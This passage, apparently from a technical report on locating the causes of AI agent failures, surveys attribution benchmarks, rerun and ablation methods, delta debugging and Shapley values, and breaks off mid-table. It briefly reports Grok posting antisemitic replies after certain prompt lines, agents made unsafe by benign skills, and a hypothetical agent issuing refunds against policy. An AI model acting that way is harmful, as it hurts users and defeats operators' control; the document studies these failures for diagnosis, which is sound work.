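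Some of the low accuracy was due to the prompt. When *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) numbered the steps in the log and added a short reminder of the human annotators' instructions, GPT-4o's accuracy on whole logs from the hand-crafted runs rose from 6% to 24%.

### Checking steps against constraints

A judge that reads a log has to work out for itself what each step should have looked like. AgentRx, a diagnostic program from Microsoft, first has a language model write these expectations down as constraints, based on the tool descriptions, the business's policy (if there is one) and the run so far. Each constraint has a condition for when it applies and a statement that must then be true. For the airline, a constraint might apply whenever the agent calls the payment tool and require that the customer bought the ticket in the previous 24 hours.

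Code checks the constraints on structured data, and a model checks the rest. In one run in τ-bench's simulated shop, the agent said that 11 T-shirt options were available, and AgentRx checked this by recounting the options in the tool's reply. AgentRx lists every violation with its step and the evidence, and a judge model uses the list to choose the critical step. The judge may disregard a violation if the context explains it.

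Barke and colleagues tested this on 39 failed runs from the same shop, which has a written policy. GPT-5 found the right step in 29.9% of the runs without the list of violations and 42.7% with it. For an agent that handles faults in cloud services, the list raised accuracy only from 80.2% to 81.7%, but those runs had a median of just three steps. A cheaper version, which generates all the constraints at once, cost about 18 cents per run, compared with 5 cents for the judge alone.

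A real violation can be a symptom of a failure rather than its cause. In one run, the orchestrator planned as if it had downloaded a PDF when it had not. The list of violations drew attention to step 51, where a safety filter blocked the run, and the judge mistakenly identified the filter as the cause.

Vague or incomplete instructions can also lead to wrong or missing constraints. A model that turns "recent bookings" into a constraint has to interpret "recent", just as the airline's agent did. If it also counts nine days as recent, AgentRx will not flag step 4. If the policy omits the time limit, the model cannot derive a constraint for it.

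### Following how an error spreads

The steps after an error often look worse than the error itself. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this downstream contamination. For example, a plausible but wrong value in a tool call may lead to a series of error messages and failed retries. A method that scores each step separately may then identify the last retry as the error.

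Dependency methods try to avoid this by tracking what each step takes from earlier ones. Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, first have a model describe how the task should go, based on the task, the agents' prompts, the tools and the wrong final answer. The model does not see the steps in between, so the agent's own mistaken reasoning can't influence the description. FALAT then compares the run with the description, collects suspicious steps and labels the links between them. Three of its six labels would matter most in the refund run:

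- Correction: step 3 repairs step 2, so FALAT drops step 2.
- Follow-up: step 6 builds on step 5, which builds on step 4, so suspicion moves back to step 4.
- Error shift: step 4 introduces a new error, so it stays on the list as a possible source.

The other labels mark repetition, unrelated steps and unused results. FALAT keeps at most three candidates and assesses whether correcting each one would have produced the right answer. With the best model for each set, it found the labelled step in 46.0% of the generated runs and 29.1% of the hand-crafted ones.

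SOAP, a method by Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, scores each step from a small model's activations and raises the score if suspicious later steps depend on it. It finds these dependencies from a model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of a text influences how the model processes another. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) works backwards from the final result, following handovers between agents and distinctive numbers or phrases that recur. The judge then reads the linked steps in detail and only a brief overview of the others.

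### Results by late 2026

General-purpose models have also become better at finding the step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several recent ones without any special method. The table shows how often each approach named exactly the labelled step in Who&When.

| Source | Approach | Generated runs | Hand-crafted runs |
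| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o, step by step (2025) | 15.3% to 25.5% | 7.0% to 8.8% |
| Rafi and colleagues | FALAT | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | SOAP | 47.6% | 34.5% |
| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Luo and colleagues | CoLFA with GLM-5.3-Flash | 54.8% | 29.3% |
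| Luo and colleagues | CoLFA with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 52.4% | 32.8% |

The rows are only roughly comparable because CoLFA, unlike SOAP, had the correct answer to each question, and some tests used only part of the benchmark. The percentages from Zheng and colleagues fit sets of 63 and 28 runs, so 39.3% would mean 11 of 28 runs.

Comparisons are more informative when every method uses the same model. *Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight methods with GLM-5.2 on all 184 runs. Reading the whole log found the labelled step in 17.9% of runs, reading step by step in 27.2%, halving in 31.5% and AgentRx in 38.6%. The paper's own method, DeFA, which also follows dependencies, found it in 52.7%. DeFA came within three steps of the label in 71.7% of runs, which may be enough for a developer who will read the surrounding steps anyway.

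Long runs are still difficult. Luo and colleagues also tested CoLFA, this time without the correct answers, on LongRCA, a benchmark of 1,140 failed runs that average 156 steps. CoLFA found the exact step in at most 23.6% of the runs, and its guesses were off by about 35 steps on average.

DeFA did much better on 300 runs from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, scoring 80.3%. The same model scored 69.7% when it read the whole log, almost four times its score on the original Who&When. In the newer benchmark, researchers insert a mistake into a run, so they know where it is. An inserted mistake may be easier to spot than a natural one, but the size of the gap between the two benchmarks also raises doubts about the original labels.

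### How far people agree on the step

The three experts who labelled Who&When spent 84 hours on it and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Chen and colleagues measured agreement for their own benchmark, TraceElephant, published in April 2026, which contains 220 failed runs. They used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Before any discussion, the annotators reached 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step. They then settled the uncertain cases together, so each run has a single label, but another group of experts might have chosen a different one.

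Incomplete logs account for some of the uncertainty. Who&When records what the agents wrote but leaves out much of what they read, including prompts. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes the failure impossible to attribute reliably in at least 21% of its runs. In TraceElephant, which has the full record, a judge that could search the files found the faulty step in 30% of runs. When the researchers removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system, this fell to 17%.

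More complete logs would not settle every case, because some runs have no single decisive step. Ma and colleagues re-examined 29 Who&When labels and found 14 uncertain. In nine of the 14, the run contained several attempts. In one such run, the agents made four attempts, starting with scrolling to look for a web page and then trying a calendar under a new plan. Each attempt can have its own decisive step, since correcting any of those steps might have rescued the run. In seven of the 14, the researchers saw no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5's answer matched the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones.

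A run can have two independent faults, so that correcting only one of them is not enough. Wang and colleagues recorded a second independent fault in 34 of 95 failed runs. Rafi and colleagues allow for this by defining the answer as the smallest set of steps that, if corrected together, would produce the right result, although only one step is labeled in the benchmark.

Something other than an agent's step may cause a run to fail. In 26 of the 58 hand-crafted Who&When runs, the model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written, and in 21 of those 25, the label attributes the failure to an agent other than the orchestrator. Wang and colleagues found these crashes with a simple text search, so this result does not depend on Claude's annotations. Some of the blamed agents may have made serious mistakes earlier,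 but a method can match such a label without identifying what ended the run.

### Changing a step and running the rest again

Reruns can test a suspected step without relying on labels. DoVer splits a failed run into its separate attempts, and a model identifies a suspected faulty step in each. Another call to the model writes an edit to either the orchestrator's plan or an instruction the orchestrator gave another agent. The harness restores the run to that point, makes the edit and lets the agents continue. A successful rerun supports the model's diagnosis, while a failed one counts against it if the agents carried out the edit faithfully.

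DoVer's edits turned 18% of failed attempts into successes on one set of questions and 28% on another. DoVer confirmed or refuted between 30% and 60% of the proposals. In TraceElephant, letting the judge test its guesses with reruns raised its accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tests the steps directly, without an initial guess. A model writes three small corrections for a step, and CausalFlow works out what would have followed from each. The step counts as responsible if at least one correction leads to success. CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%), but it ran the corrected version only for programming tasks, which account for 201 of the repairs. For mathematics, web questions and medical research, a model predicted the outcome.

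Accepting one success out of three can be misleading when an agent's behaviour varies between runs. Suppose the airline's agent refuses the late refund in one out of five reruns from step 4 without any edit. A useless edit would then look like a repair 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the time, because at least one of the three reruns would include a refusal. Developers need to rerun the unedited step as well and compare how often each version succeeds.

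They also need to know that the restored run matches the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, note that neither DoVer nor CausalFlow reports measuring this. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes fail at random, and continued from each with a fixed program in place of a language model. Restored copies of the same state always behaved identically to each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the position of the random number generator. Restoring that as well made all 24 match. The final result was the same in every case, so checking only the final result would have missed the problem.

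Even a perfect rerun shows only that changing a step can prevent the failure. Stopping the payment at step 7 of the refund run works as well as correcting the note at step 4, but it doesn't explain why the agent considered the ticket recent.

### Pausing a run

*AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) describes a debugger for agents that write software. Like an ordinary debugger, it uses breakpoints, which it places before and after every call to the model and every use of a tool. While the agent is paused, the developer can edit the prompt, the model's reply, the tool call or the tool's output, and then resume the run. Hutter and Pradel connected the debugger to three existing agents by changing 39 to 42 lines of code in each.

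With a similar tool, the airline's developers could stop the agent just before step 4, replace "recent bookings" with the 24-hour limit in the prompt, and see what it writes in its notes. They would have a result within seconds, although a single continuation could still differ from the original run by chance.

Hutter and Pradel tested AgentStepper with twelve people. Some used it, while the others read the raw logs with any tool they liked. Both groups answered questions about one run and looked for the bugs behind two others. They understood the run about equally well, with average scores of 67% for AgentStepper users and 64% for the others. AgentStepper users found the bugs in 60% of cases, compared with 17% for the others, and rated their frustration at 2.4 out of 7, compared with 5.4. The study was small, and because the bugs were in the agents' program code, it does not show whether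 breakpoints help people find a misleading sentence in a prompt.

### From the step to the text

Suppose one of these methods correctly identifies step 4, where the agent described a nine-day-old ticket as a recent booking. The vague phrase in the refund policy is an obvious possible cause, but there are others. The service guide or system prompt might also have encouraged generosity, the refund skill might have needed an instruction to compare dates, or the model might have made the same mistake with a clear policy.

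Some methods also label the kind of failure. AgentRx has nine labels, including failure to follow instructions, misreading a tool's output and an incomplete request from the user. These describe what happened in the run, so a developer who learns that the agent failed to follow an instruction still has to find out whether the instruction was clear. The labels can also be wrong. Incomplete requests caused about a third of the failures in the shop runs, more than any other cause, and AgentRx recognised none of them in a detailed test.

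Wang and colleagues did ask whether the instructions were at fault. They attributed only 4 of 95 failures to a task description that was defective from the start, and 40 to a wrong decision made with adequate information. These agents were mostly answering questions from the web, so the proportions may be very different for an agent that has to apply a company's policies. Claude also had to judge from one run whether the information was adequate, which is what is disputed in the refund policy case.

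Knowing which step went wrong can still help developers improve the text. Deng and colleagues passed DeFA's diagnoses to Trace2Skill, which uses a model to revise skills based on past runs. With the resulting skills, agents answered 6 to 15 percentage points more new tasks correctly than with skills revised using Trace2Skill's usual analysis. But, as with any rewrite, the gain does not show which sentence in the old skill caused the trouble. To find the sentence behind the mistake at step 4, the airline's developers would have to vary the text the agent had when it wrote the note, or look for passages associated with the same mistake across many runs.

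## Testing a passage by removing or changing it

Once the airline's developers know that the agent went wrong at step 4, when it recorded a nine-day-old ticket as a recent booking, they can experiment with the text it had at that point. Suppose they suspect the refund policy's sentence "The airline refunds recent bookings in full" and the system prompt's instruction to give customers the benefit of the doubt. They can delete or reword either one, run the agent again and see whether the late refunds stop.

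### Removing one passage

An ablation removes one part of a system and measures what changes. For a passage in an agent's instructions, the procedure has five steps:

1. Write a yes-or-no question about the behaviour, such as "Did the agent refund a ticket more than 24 hours old?"
2. Fix the model and its settings, the tools, the harness, the test cases and the rest of the text.
3. Run the agent many times with the full text and count how often the answer is yes.
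4. Remove one passage and run the agent the same number of times.
5. Put the passage back before removing another.

In a hypothetical test, the agent pays the late refund in 48 of 60 runs with the full text, in 9 of 60 without the sentence about the benefit of the doubt, and in 46 of 60 without the sentence giving the airline's postal address. The sentence about the benefit of the doubt clearly matters, but the difference of two runs for the postal address could easily be chance.

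Deleting the whole refund policy would probably stop all refunds, not just the late ones, so the test cases still need to include a ticket bought that morning.

Jarmak warns that a comparison isolates the effect of the removed part only if the model, tasks, token budget and harness version stay the same. Dong and colleagues apply the same logic to a whole skill, using paired runs with and without it.

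Some passages can't be removed, because the task makes no sense without them. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a model explaining code that contains the function `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 responses, the model gave the wrong range for the function's results, apparently because it relied on the names "max" and "min" instead of working through the arithmetic. When the researchers' software renamed the two parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses. The airline's developers could reword "recent bookings" in the same way.

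Karvonen and colleagues take two precautions that would help here. They choose the yes-or-no question before making any edits, so nobody can adjust it to suit the results. They also check that an edit changes only one thing and that its effect recurs when another agent makes the same change in its own way. Each of these checks eliminated about a tenth of the edits.

### Three lines in Grok's prompt

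Ablation has helped explain at least one notorious failure. Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that Grok began posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler on 8 July 2025, sometimes unprompted, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler".

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before, xAI had updated code that feeds into Grok. The update unexpectedly brought back outdated instructions on how to interpret users' posts. xAI noticed the replies the next morning, but the update was live for 16 hours before the company temporarily disabled the bot.

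To find the wording responsible, xAI ran what it called "multiple ablations and experiments". It then named three lines:

- Grok should tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct".
- Grok should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response.
- Grok should reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and not repeat information from the original post.

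According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engaging replies ahead of its core values in some circumstances, and to reinforce any views users had already expressed in a thread, including hateful ones. The lines about tone and engagement look harmless on their own. Matching the tone of a post about gardening does little damage, so tests without hostile threads could have missed the problem.

xAI published its conclusion but not its measurements. Outsiders therefore don't know how often Grok misbehaved without each line, or whether any one of the three would have been enough to cause the failure. The company could also have described the fault as a defect in the code, since nobody had meant to use these instructions any more. Its repair dealt with that side too. It removed the outdated code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt.

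### A length limit in Claude Code

Anthropic had a harder case in spring 2026, because the effect was small and other changes overlapped with it. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how the company prepared its coding agent for Claude Opus 4.7, a new model that tended to write at length. Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task required more detail. It found no regressions in several weeks of internal testing, and released the line with the new model on 16 April.

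Users had been complaining about the quality of Claude Code since early March. While investigating, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of tests than before. One test showed that a line caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic withdrew that line on 20 April.

The line had been live for only four days, so it can't explain complaints from March. Two other changes accounted for those:

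- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning that the model does before it answers, because long pauses made the program look frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a change that was supposed to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the deletion happen again at every later turn, so the agent kept forgetting why it had done things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.

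Each change affected different users at different times, and together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. The forgetting bug was hard to reproduce, partly because an unrelated display change hid it in most sessions. An investigator looking for a single cause would have found that no single edit resolved all the complaints.

The 3% drop is also weaker evidence than the Grok case appears to be, because a team that runs many tests on many lines will find some drops by chance. Anthropic did not publish the number of lines, tests or runs. Two models showed the same drop, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Removing a line about length also carries little risk. Anthropic attributes the harm to the line "in combination with other prompt changes", so removing it from a different version of the prompt might have had no effect.

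InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the late discovery partly to tests that were too narrow. It also mentions a user who reported that the prompt still contained instructions to be brief after the withdrawal. This user wrote a script to counteract them and saw better results, which InfoQ takes as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. But the script countered five kinds of failure at once, so the improvement is poor evidence about any one line. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt and continues to remove lines one by one to measure their effects.

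### When two lines share the blame

Removing lines one at a time can give the wrong answer even when every measurement is perfect. Call two lines A and B, and suppose that the agent always pays the late refund or always refuses it, depending on which lines it has:

| Lines in the text | If either line is enough | If both lines are needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | Pays | Pays |
| Only A | Pays | Refuses |
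| Only B | Pays | Refuses |
| Neither | Refuses | Refuses |

Line A could be the sentence about "recent bookings", and line B could be "Offer a full refund when a customer's plans change". Each might be enough to cause the refund by itself. Removing only one would then change nothing because the other is still there, so neither line would appear to cause the refund.

If line B is instead the sentence about the benefit of the doubt, the agent might pay late refunds only when it has both lines. Removing either one would then stop the late refunds, so each line looks like the cause.

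The developers must repair both lines if either alone can cause the failure, but only one if the failure requires both, so they need to know which is the case. With two suspected lines, they can find out by testing all four combinations. With more lines, they could also remove every pair, which for 20 lines means 190 further tests. Even that would miss a failure that any one of three lines could cause. Testing every combination of 20 lines would require 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, versions of the text.

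### Halving the text

Delta debugging avoids testing most of these combinations. It is an established method for shortening a long input that makes a program fail while preserving the failure. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) describes the algorithm, which splits the input in two and tests each half. If one half still causes the failure, the algorithm discards the other and repeats the process on the half it kept. If neither does, it cuts the input into smaller pieces, tests each piece alone and then tests the input with each piece removed in turn. It stops when removing any single remaining element would make the failure disappear.

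Suppose the text about refunds has eight sentences, and the late refund requires both sentence 3 ("recent bookings") and sentence 6 (the benefit of the doubt). Without them, the agent passes the customer to a human. The search then runs as follows:

| Sentences left | Versions tested | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 8 | 1–4 alone; 5–8 alone | No late refund |
| 1 to 8 | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8, each alone | No late refund |
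| 1 to 8 | All except 1–2 | Late refund, so drop 1 and 2 |
| 3 to 8 | All except 5–6; all except 7–8 | Late refund without 7–8, so drop them |
| 3 to 6 | 3, 4, 5 and 6, each alone | No late refund |
| 3 to 6 | All except 3; all except 4 | Late refund without 4, so drop it |
| 3, 5 and 6 | All except 5 | Late refund, so drop 5 |

The search finds sentences 3 and 6 after testing 16 of the 256 possible versions. If a single sentence were responsible, the search would need to test at most six. But if either sentence could cause the late refunds on its own, the search would keep the half with sentence 3, discard the half with sentence 6 and report only sentence 3. The developers would learn about sentence 6 when they repaired sentence 3 and the late refunds continued.

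A shortened text can also fail for a new reason. *SEDCoT* (2026), which describes a system for translating COBOL programs, points out that a search that checks only for a pass or a fail can't distinguish between causes. In its example, the search shrinks an input to "ab" because "ab" also makes the program crash. The same problem occurs if the search deletes a time limit from an agent's refund policy. The agent may then pay because the text no longer forbids it, and the search will count this as the original failure.

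### Delta debugging on prompts

Researchers have begun to use delta debugging on text for language models. *DDOR* (2026) looks for the phrase that makes a model refuse a harmless request. One model refused to help with a misleading email for a security training exercise, and the search narrowed the cause to the words "create misleading". The airline's developers want something similar, although a one-sentence request is much easier to search than a library.

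Other work instead looks for the smallest text that preserves good behaviour. *SkillReducer* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) shortens the descriptions that agents use to choose skills. It splits a description into clauses and tests whether, after some are removed, a model still picks the right skill from a list that includes four similar skills and a decoy that another model invented. The number of tests grows roughly as n log n for n clauses, instead of 2ⁿ for testing every combination. The descriptions became 48% shorter on average.

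The method assumes that if a few clauses are enough, adding more will not spoil the result. This isn't always true of instructions, because one sentence can cancel another. The quick test can also be too lenient, so Gao and colleagues try each shortened description in the real agent. If the agent no longer opens the skill when it should, the software puts back up to three deleted clauses. If that doesn't help, it restores the original description.

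*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) applied the same idea to a 1,749-character worked example that showed models how to turn programming requests into logical notation. Across six freely available models, each at two levels of randomness, the search removed an average of 65.3% of the characters without changing the output. The models mostly needed the example's labels and logical structure, and could do without much of its prose.

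The parts of the example that were necessary varied by model. The search removed 87.3% of the example for one model and only 38.4% for another. With randomness at its lowest setting, the reduced version that worked for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters failed for all five other models. A passage that seems unnecessary in tests with one model may therefore be essential for the next, so developers have a reason to repeat their ablations after an upgrade.

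### Random outcomes

Standard delta debugging decides after a single run whether a shortened input still causes the failure. This works badly for an agent. Suppose the agent pays late refunds in 30% of runs when a certain sentence is present and 2% when it is absent. The half of the text containing the sentence will produce no late refund in 70% of runs, and the search will then move on to other text. The chance of three correct halvings in a row is 0.3³, or 2.7%.

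Repeating each test solves this. If the developers run every version 20 times and count it as faulty when at least three runs end in a late refund, they will identify a faulty version 96% of the time and wrongly flag a harmless one less than 1% of the time. However, the 16 tests in the table would then take 320 runs.

Valle and colleagues faced the same difficulty with software for lifts and robots, where one simulated run can take a lot of time and computation. To reduce computation, some of their methods provisionally accept a promising reduction, save the earlier version and do the repeated runs later. If these runs show that the failure has disappeared, the search returns to the saved version. The shortened inputs often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals did, because the search had removed events that added only random variation. If the same is true of prompts, later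 experiments on a shortened text would also need less computation.

Alfageeh and colleagues used a lighter safeguard. A shortened example passed only if the model gave the right output twice, and one that worked the first time but not the second counted as unresolved. Two runs were not always enough. One model's shortened example passed, but in ten further runs the model produced one of the required expressions only once.

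### Dividing the blame

Shapley values offer a way to share responsibility among several lines. The idea comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. Let v(S) be the rate of late refunds when the text contains the set of lines S. Imagine adding the lines one at a time, in every possible order. The Shapley value of line i is its average effect at the moment it joins:

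φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(lines before i, plus i) − v(lines before i)]

If either line A or line B is enough, whichever is added first raises the rate from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each line comes first in one of the two possible orders, so each averages one half. If both lines are needed, whichever is added last raises the rate from 0 to 1, so each line again averages one half.

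This improves on removing one line at a time, which would have attributed either none of the failure or all of it to each line. But the two situations get identical values even though they need different fixes.

A regression can separate them. The developers run the agent on a sample of combinations and fit an equation to the results, with a weight for each line and a weight for each pair. Writing a = 1 if line A is present and 0 if it is absent, and b likewise for B, the rate of late refunds is

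a + b − ab if either line is enough, and ab if both are needed.

The pair's weight is −1 in one case and +1 in the other. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) uses this approach, and its equations explained 72% to 77% of the variation in results on arithmetic tasks.

In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) used a prompt with only five removable blocks and tested all 32 combinations instead of a sample. The blocks told the agent how to plan, use search tools, keep notes in memory, structure its reasoning and reflect on each result. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, answered 100 questions with each combination, and Liu scored the answers from 0 to 1. The table compares each block's Shapley value with the drop in score when Liu removed only that block from the full prompt. A negative number means that the block lowered the score.

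| Block | Score lost by removing it | Shapley value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool use | 0.183 | 0.177 |
| Structured reasoning | 0.068 | 0.028 |
| Reflection | 0.000 | 0.004 |
| Planning | −0.003 | −0.029 |
| Memory | −0.044 | −0.016 |

Both methods identify tool use as by far the most important block, but the most harmful block is memory according to removal and planning according to the Shapley values. Liu settled part of this disagreement by repeating the test with ten random seeds. The prompt without the memory block averaged 0.170 and the full prompt 0.177, so the apparent benefit of removing memory disappeared.

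The measured effect of a block also depended on which other blocks were present. Adding structured reasoning to tool use alone lowered the score by 0.068, but adding it to tool use, planning and reflection raised it by 0.094. Individual reversals like this could be due to chance. An equation with one weight per block and no terms for pairs of blocks explained 91.6% of the variation in scores, and adding pair terms made its predictions worse. This is encouraging for developers who remove one block at a time, at least when the blocks have distinct jobs, as these did. Sentences that all concern the same refund are more likely to interact.

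With a stronger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scores barely differed across the eight combinations Liu tested, ranging from 0.395 to 0.398. However, the task was answering questions, and the blocks contained general advice rather than facts about a particular company.

Random outputs from language models also complicate the use of Shapley values. *llmSHAP* (2025) points out that the theory assumes a fixed output for each input, so the properties that make the division fair may no longer hold. Developers can use average rates over many runs instead of single results, but they then have to repeat those runs for every combination they test.

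### Side effects of a removal

Deleting a passage also shortens the prompt and moves everything after it. Jarmak cites deleting a skill as an example of a comparison that changes two things at once, the guidance and the prompt's length.

*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed either the procedures or the descriptions from a set of skills and ran agents on three safety tests. Without the procedures, the rate of unsafe execution fell by 19.4, 13.9 and 7.7 percentage points. Without the descriptions, it fell by 8.0 points on one test but rose by 4.9 on another. The procedures seem to contribute to the unsafe behaviour, but the versions also differ in length, as the researchers note, which could have affected the results.

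Order can matter too. In a preliminary test by Liu, the gap between the best and worst order of the same prompt blocks was as large as 62%.

Developers can reduce both problems by replacing the passage with neutral text of the same length instead of deleting it. The airline could replace the sentence about the benefit of the doubt with one about its check-in desks. Liu compared prompts containing real blocks with meaningless text of the same length. The prompts with real blocks scored 0.18 to 0.20, and the meaningless text scored 0.02 to 0.03. But prompts without the tool-use block scored about as badly as the meaningless text, so this may show only that the agent needed to know how to use its tools. Replacing only one passage would be a cleaner test.

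### Testing for missing text

Deleting sentences one at a time cannot identify a missing sentence as the cause of a failure. Suppose an agent grants refund requests that come too late because the policy reads "The airline refunds tickets in full to the original payment card" and nothing in the library sets a time limit. Deleting that sentence would stop the refunds, which may lead the developers to blame it, although it is true and the airline needs it.

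Insertion tests work in the opposite direction. For the late refund, the developers could keep everything else the same and try a series of additions, each giving the agent more help than the one before:

1. The fact: "The airline refunds tickets only within 24 hours of purchase."
2. The fact and an instruction to subtract the purchase time from the current time before promising a refund.
3. Both of these and the worked result: on 12 March, a ticket bought on 3 March does not qualify.

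If adding the fact alone stops the late refunds, the text was probably missing knowledge. If the agent also needs the instruction, the smallest fix includes a constraint. If the agent still issues late refunds when the text contains the answer, the developers should look at the model, the tools or the harness.

*PRECEPT* (2026) uses a ladder of this kind to improve the written security principles of coding agents. Its software reruns failing tasks with increasing guidance, up to the correct solution where one is available, using at most 100 runs for each version of the library. The paper distinguishes four causes of failure: a principle is missing, the agent did not read it, the agent misapplied it, or it is too strict. In one case of misapplication, the agent had read the relevant document but wrote a check that still accepted a dangerous web address beginning with two slashes. The fix was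 to edit the existing principle rather than add another.

A successful insertion does not prove that the old text lacked something, because the new sentence may override "recent bookings" in the policy. The developers can check by removing the suspect sentence alone, adding the new sentence alone, and then doing both. As a control, they can also insert an irrelevant sentence in the same place to make sure that the new sentence's content made the difference.

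### Varying the model, the text and the tools

All these experiments hold the model and tools constant, so they can show that changing the text prevents a failure, but not that the text was the only cause. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests the other possibilities too. The system handles customer service for food deliveries at the Chinese company Meituan, which trains its own model on the mistakes it makes with real customers. Meituan has to know which of these mistakes the model caused. If a tool reports the wrong delivery status, for example, training could teach the model to ignore the tool when the tool should have been repaired.

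For each confirmed failure, a separate and more capable model collects the conversation, the tool results, the instructions in force at the time and any recent changes to them. Where possible, the system then replays the case, independently varying the model, the instructions, and the tools or harness. It reports a defective instruction or tool to the people responsible, and uses the failure for training only if the model was at fault. If the replays can't isolate a cause, the case keeps the label "multi-cause or unknown".

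Jiang and colleagues warn that a change to the instructions did not necessarily cause a failure that happened at the same time. The Claude Code complaints, for example, overlapped with three separate changes.

In the airline example, replaying the run with a stronger model might prevent the late refund, and so might replaying it with the old model and a clearer policy. This is the same as the two-line problem, except that the two causes are a model and a document instead of two sentences. The failure needed both a vague phrase and a model that misread it, so changing either can prevent it. A label that allows several causes fits this failure better than one that forces a choice between the model and the policy.

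After five rounds of this process, the share of conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. The drop reflects the whole system, including the retraining, so it does not measure how often the replays identified the right cause. The replays also treat the instructions as a single unit, so when they suggest the instructions are the cause, somebody still has to remove, replace or insert individual passages to find out which one to change.

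## Tracing repeated mistakes back to passages in the library

Removing or rewording a passage works well once developers suspect a particular one, but a large library has thousands of passages, and each test takes many runs. In October 2026, Ge and colleagues presented SkillMorph, a system that narrows the search by looking for mistakes an agent repeats. It first compares the agent's actions in failed and successful runs. A language model then searches the skills for the text behind the most suspicious actions and revises it. The agent repeats its tasks with the revised skills, and the process starts again, with each round called a loop.

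### Making runs comparable

In the main experiments, the agent attempted each task three times per loop. SkillMorph keeps every run, including the successful ones, but the raw trajectories are hard to compare. The agent may look up a booking with one tool call in one run and three in another, and the wording varies each time. A model therefore rewrites each trajectory as a sequence of actions, describes the state before and after each action, and groups actions that mean the same thing.

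For the airline's late refund, one entry might look like this:

- State before: the agent has found the booking but has not compared the purchase date with today's date.
- Action: it tells the customer that the refund is on its way.
- State after: the customer expects a refund, and the ticket may not qualify.

The results depend on how the model groups the actions. If it puts every refund under "issues a refund", it mixes the careless ones with the correct ones. If an agent never checks the date, no step records the omission, so it appears only if the model mentions it when describing another action, as in this entry.

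### Scoring the actions

SkillMorph ranks actions with the Ochiai score, which programmers use to rank lines of code. Suppose the airline collects twelve runs, some about old tickets and some about new ones, and the agent gets six wrong.

| Action | Failing runs | Passing runs | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starts a refund before checking the purchase date | 5 | 1 | 5/√(6 × 6) = 0.83 |
| Opens the refund policy | 6 | 6 | 6/√(6 × 12) = 0.71 |
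| Looks up the wrong booking, once | 1 | 0 | 1/√(6 × 1) = 0.41 |

The passing run in the first row was about a ticket bought that morning, so skipping the check did no harm. The action still ranks first, so the developers can get a ranking from the actions that they can't get from the policy's sentences.

Now suppose this passing run was about a nine-day-old ticket instead. The agent told the customer that the refund was on its way, then noticed the purchase date, apologised and did not pay. The run still passes, but SkillMorph counts the message about the refund as evidence of failure. The agent may not catch the same mistake next time, so counting it as a success would make a harmful action look safe. Ge and colleagues add that good instructions should prevent the mistake, which would save the agent the work of correcting it.

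The action now has failure evidence from six runs and no success evidence. The number of runs with failure evidence rises from six to seven, so the action's score becomes 6/√(7 × 6), or 0.93. Opening the policy did not introduce the error, so that run still counts as a success for it, and its score falls to 6/√(7 × 12), or 0.65.

To find repaired errors in successful runs, SkillMorph has a model read a few steps before and after each action and judge whether the action introduced an error. This is easier than determining why a whole run failed. SkillMorph skips this check in failed runs and counts every action as evidence of failure, including harmless ones.

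### Comparing loops and pooling tasks

An action that occurs in two failing runs may be a problem that the last revision partly solved, one that it left alone, or one that it created. SkillMorph therefore multiplies each count by a weight that depends on the count in the previous loop:

weight = 2 × (count now + 1) / (count now + count before + 2)

| Failing runs before | Failing runs now | Weight | Adjusted count |
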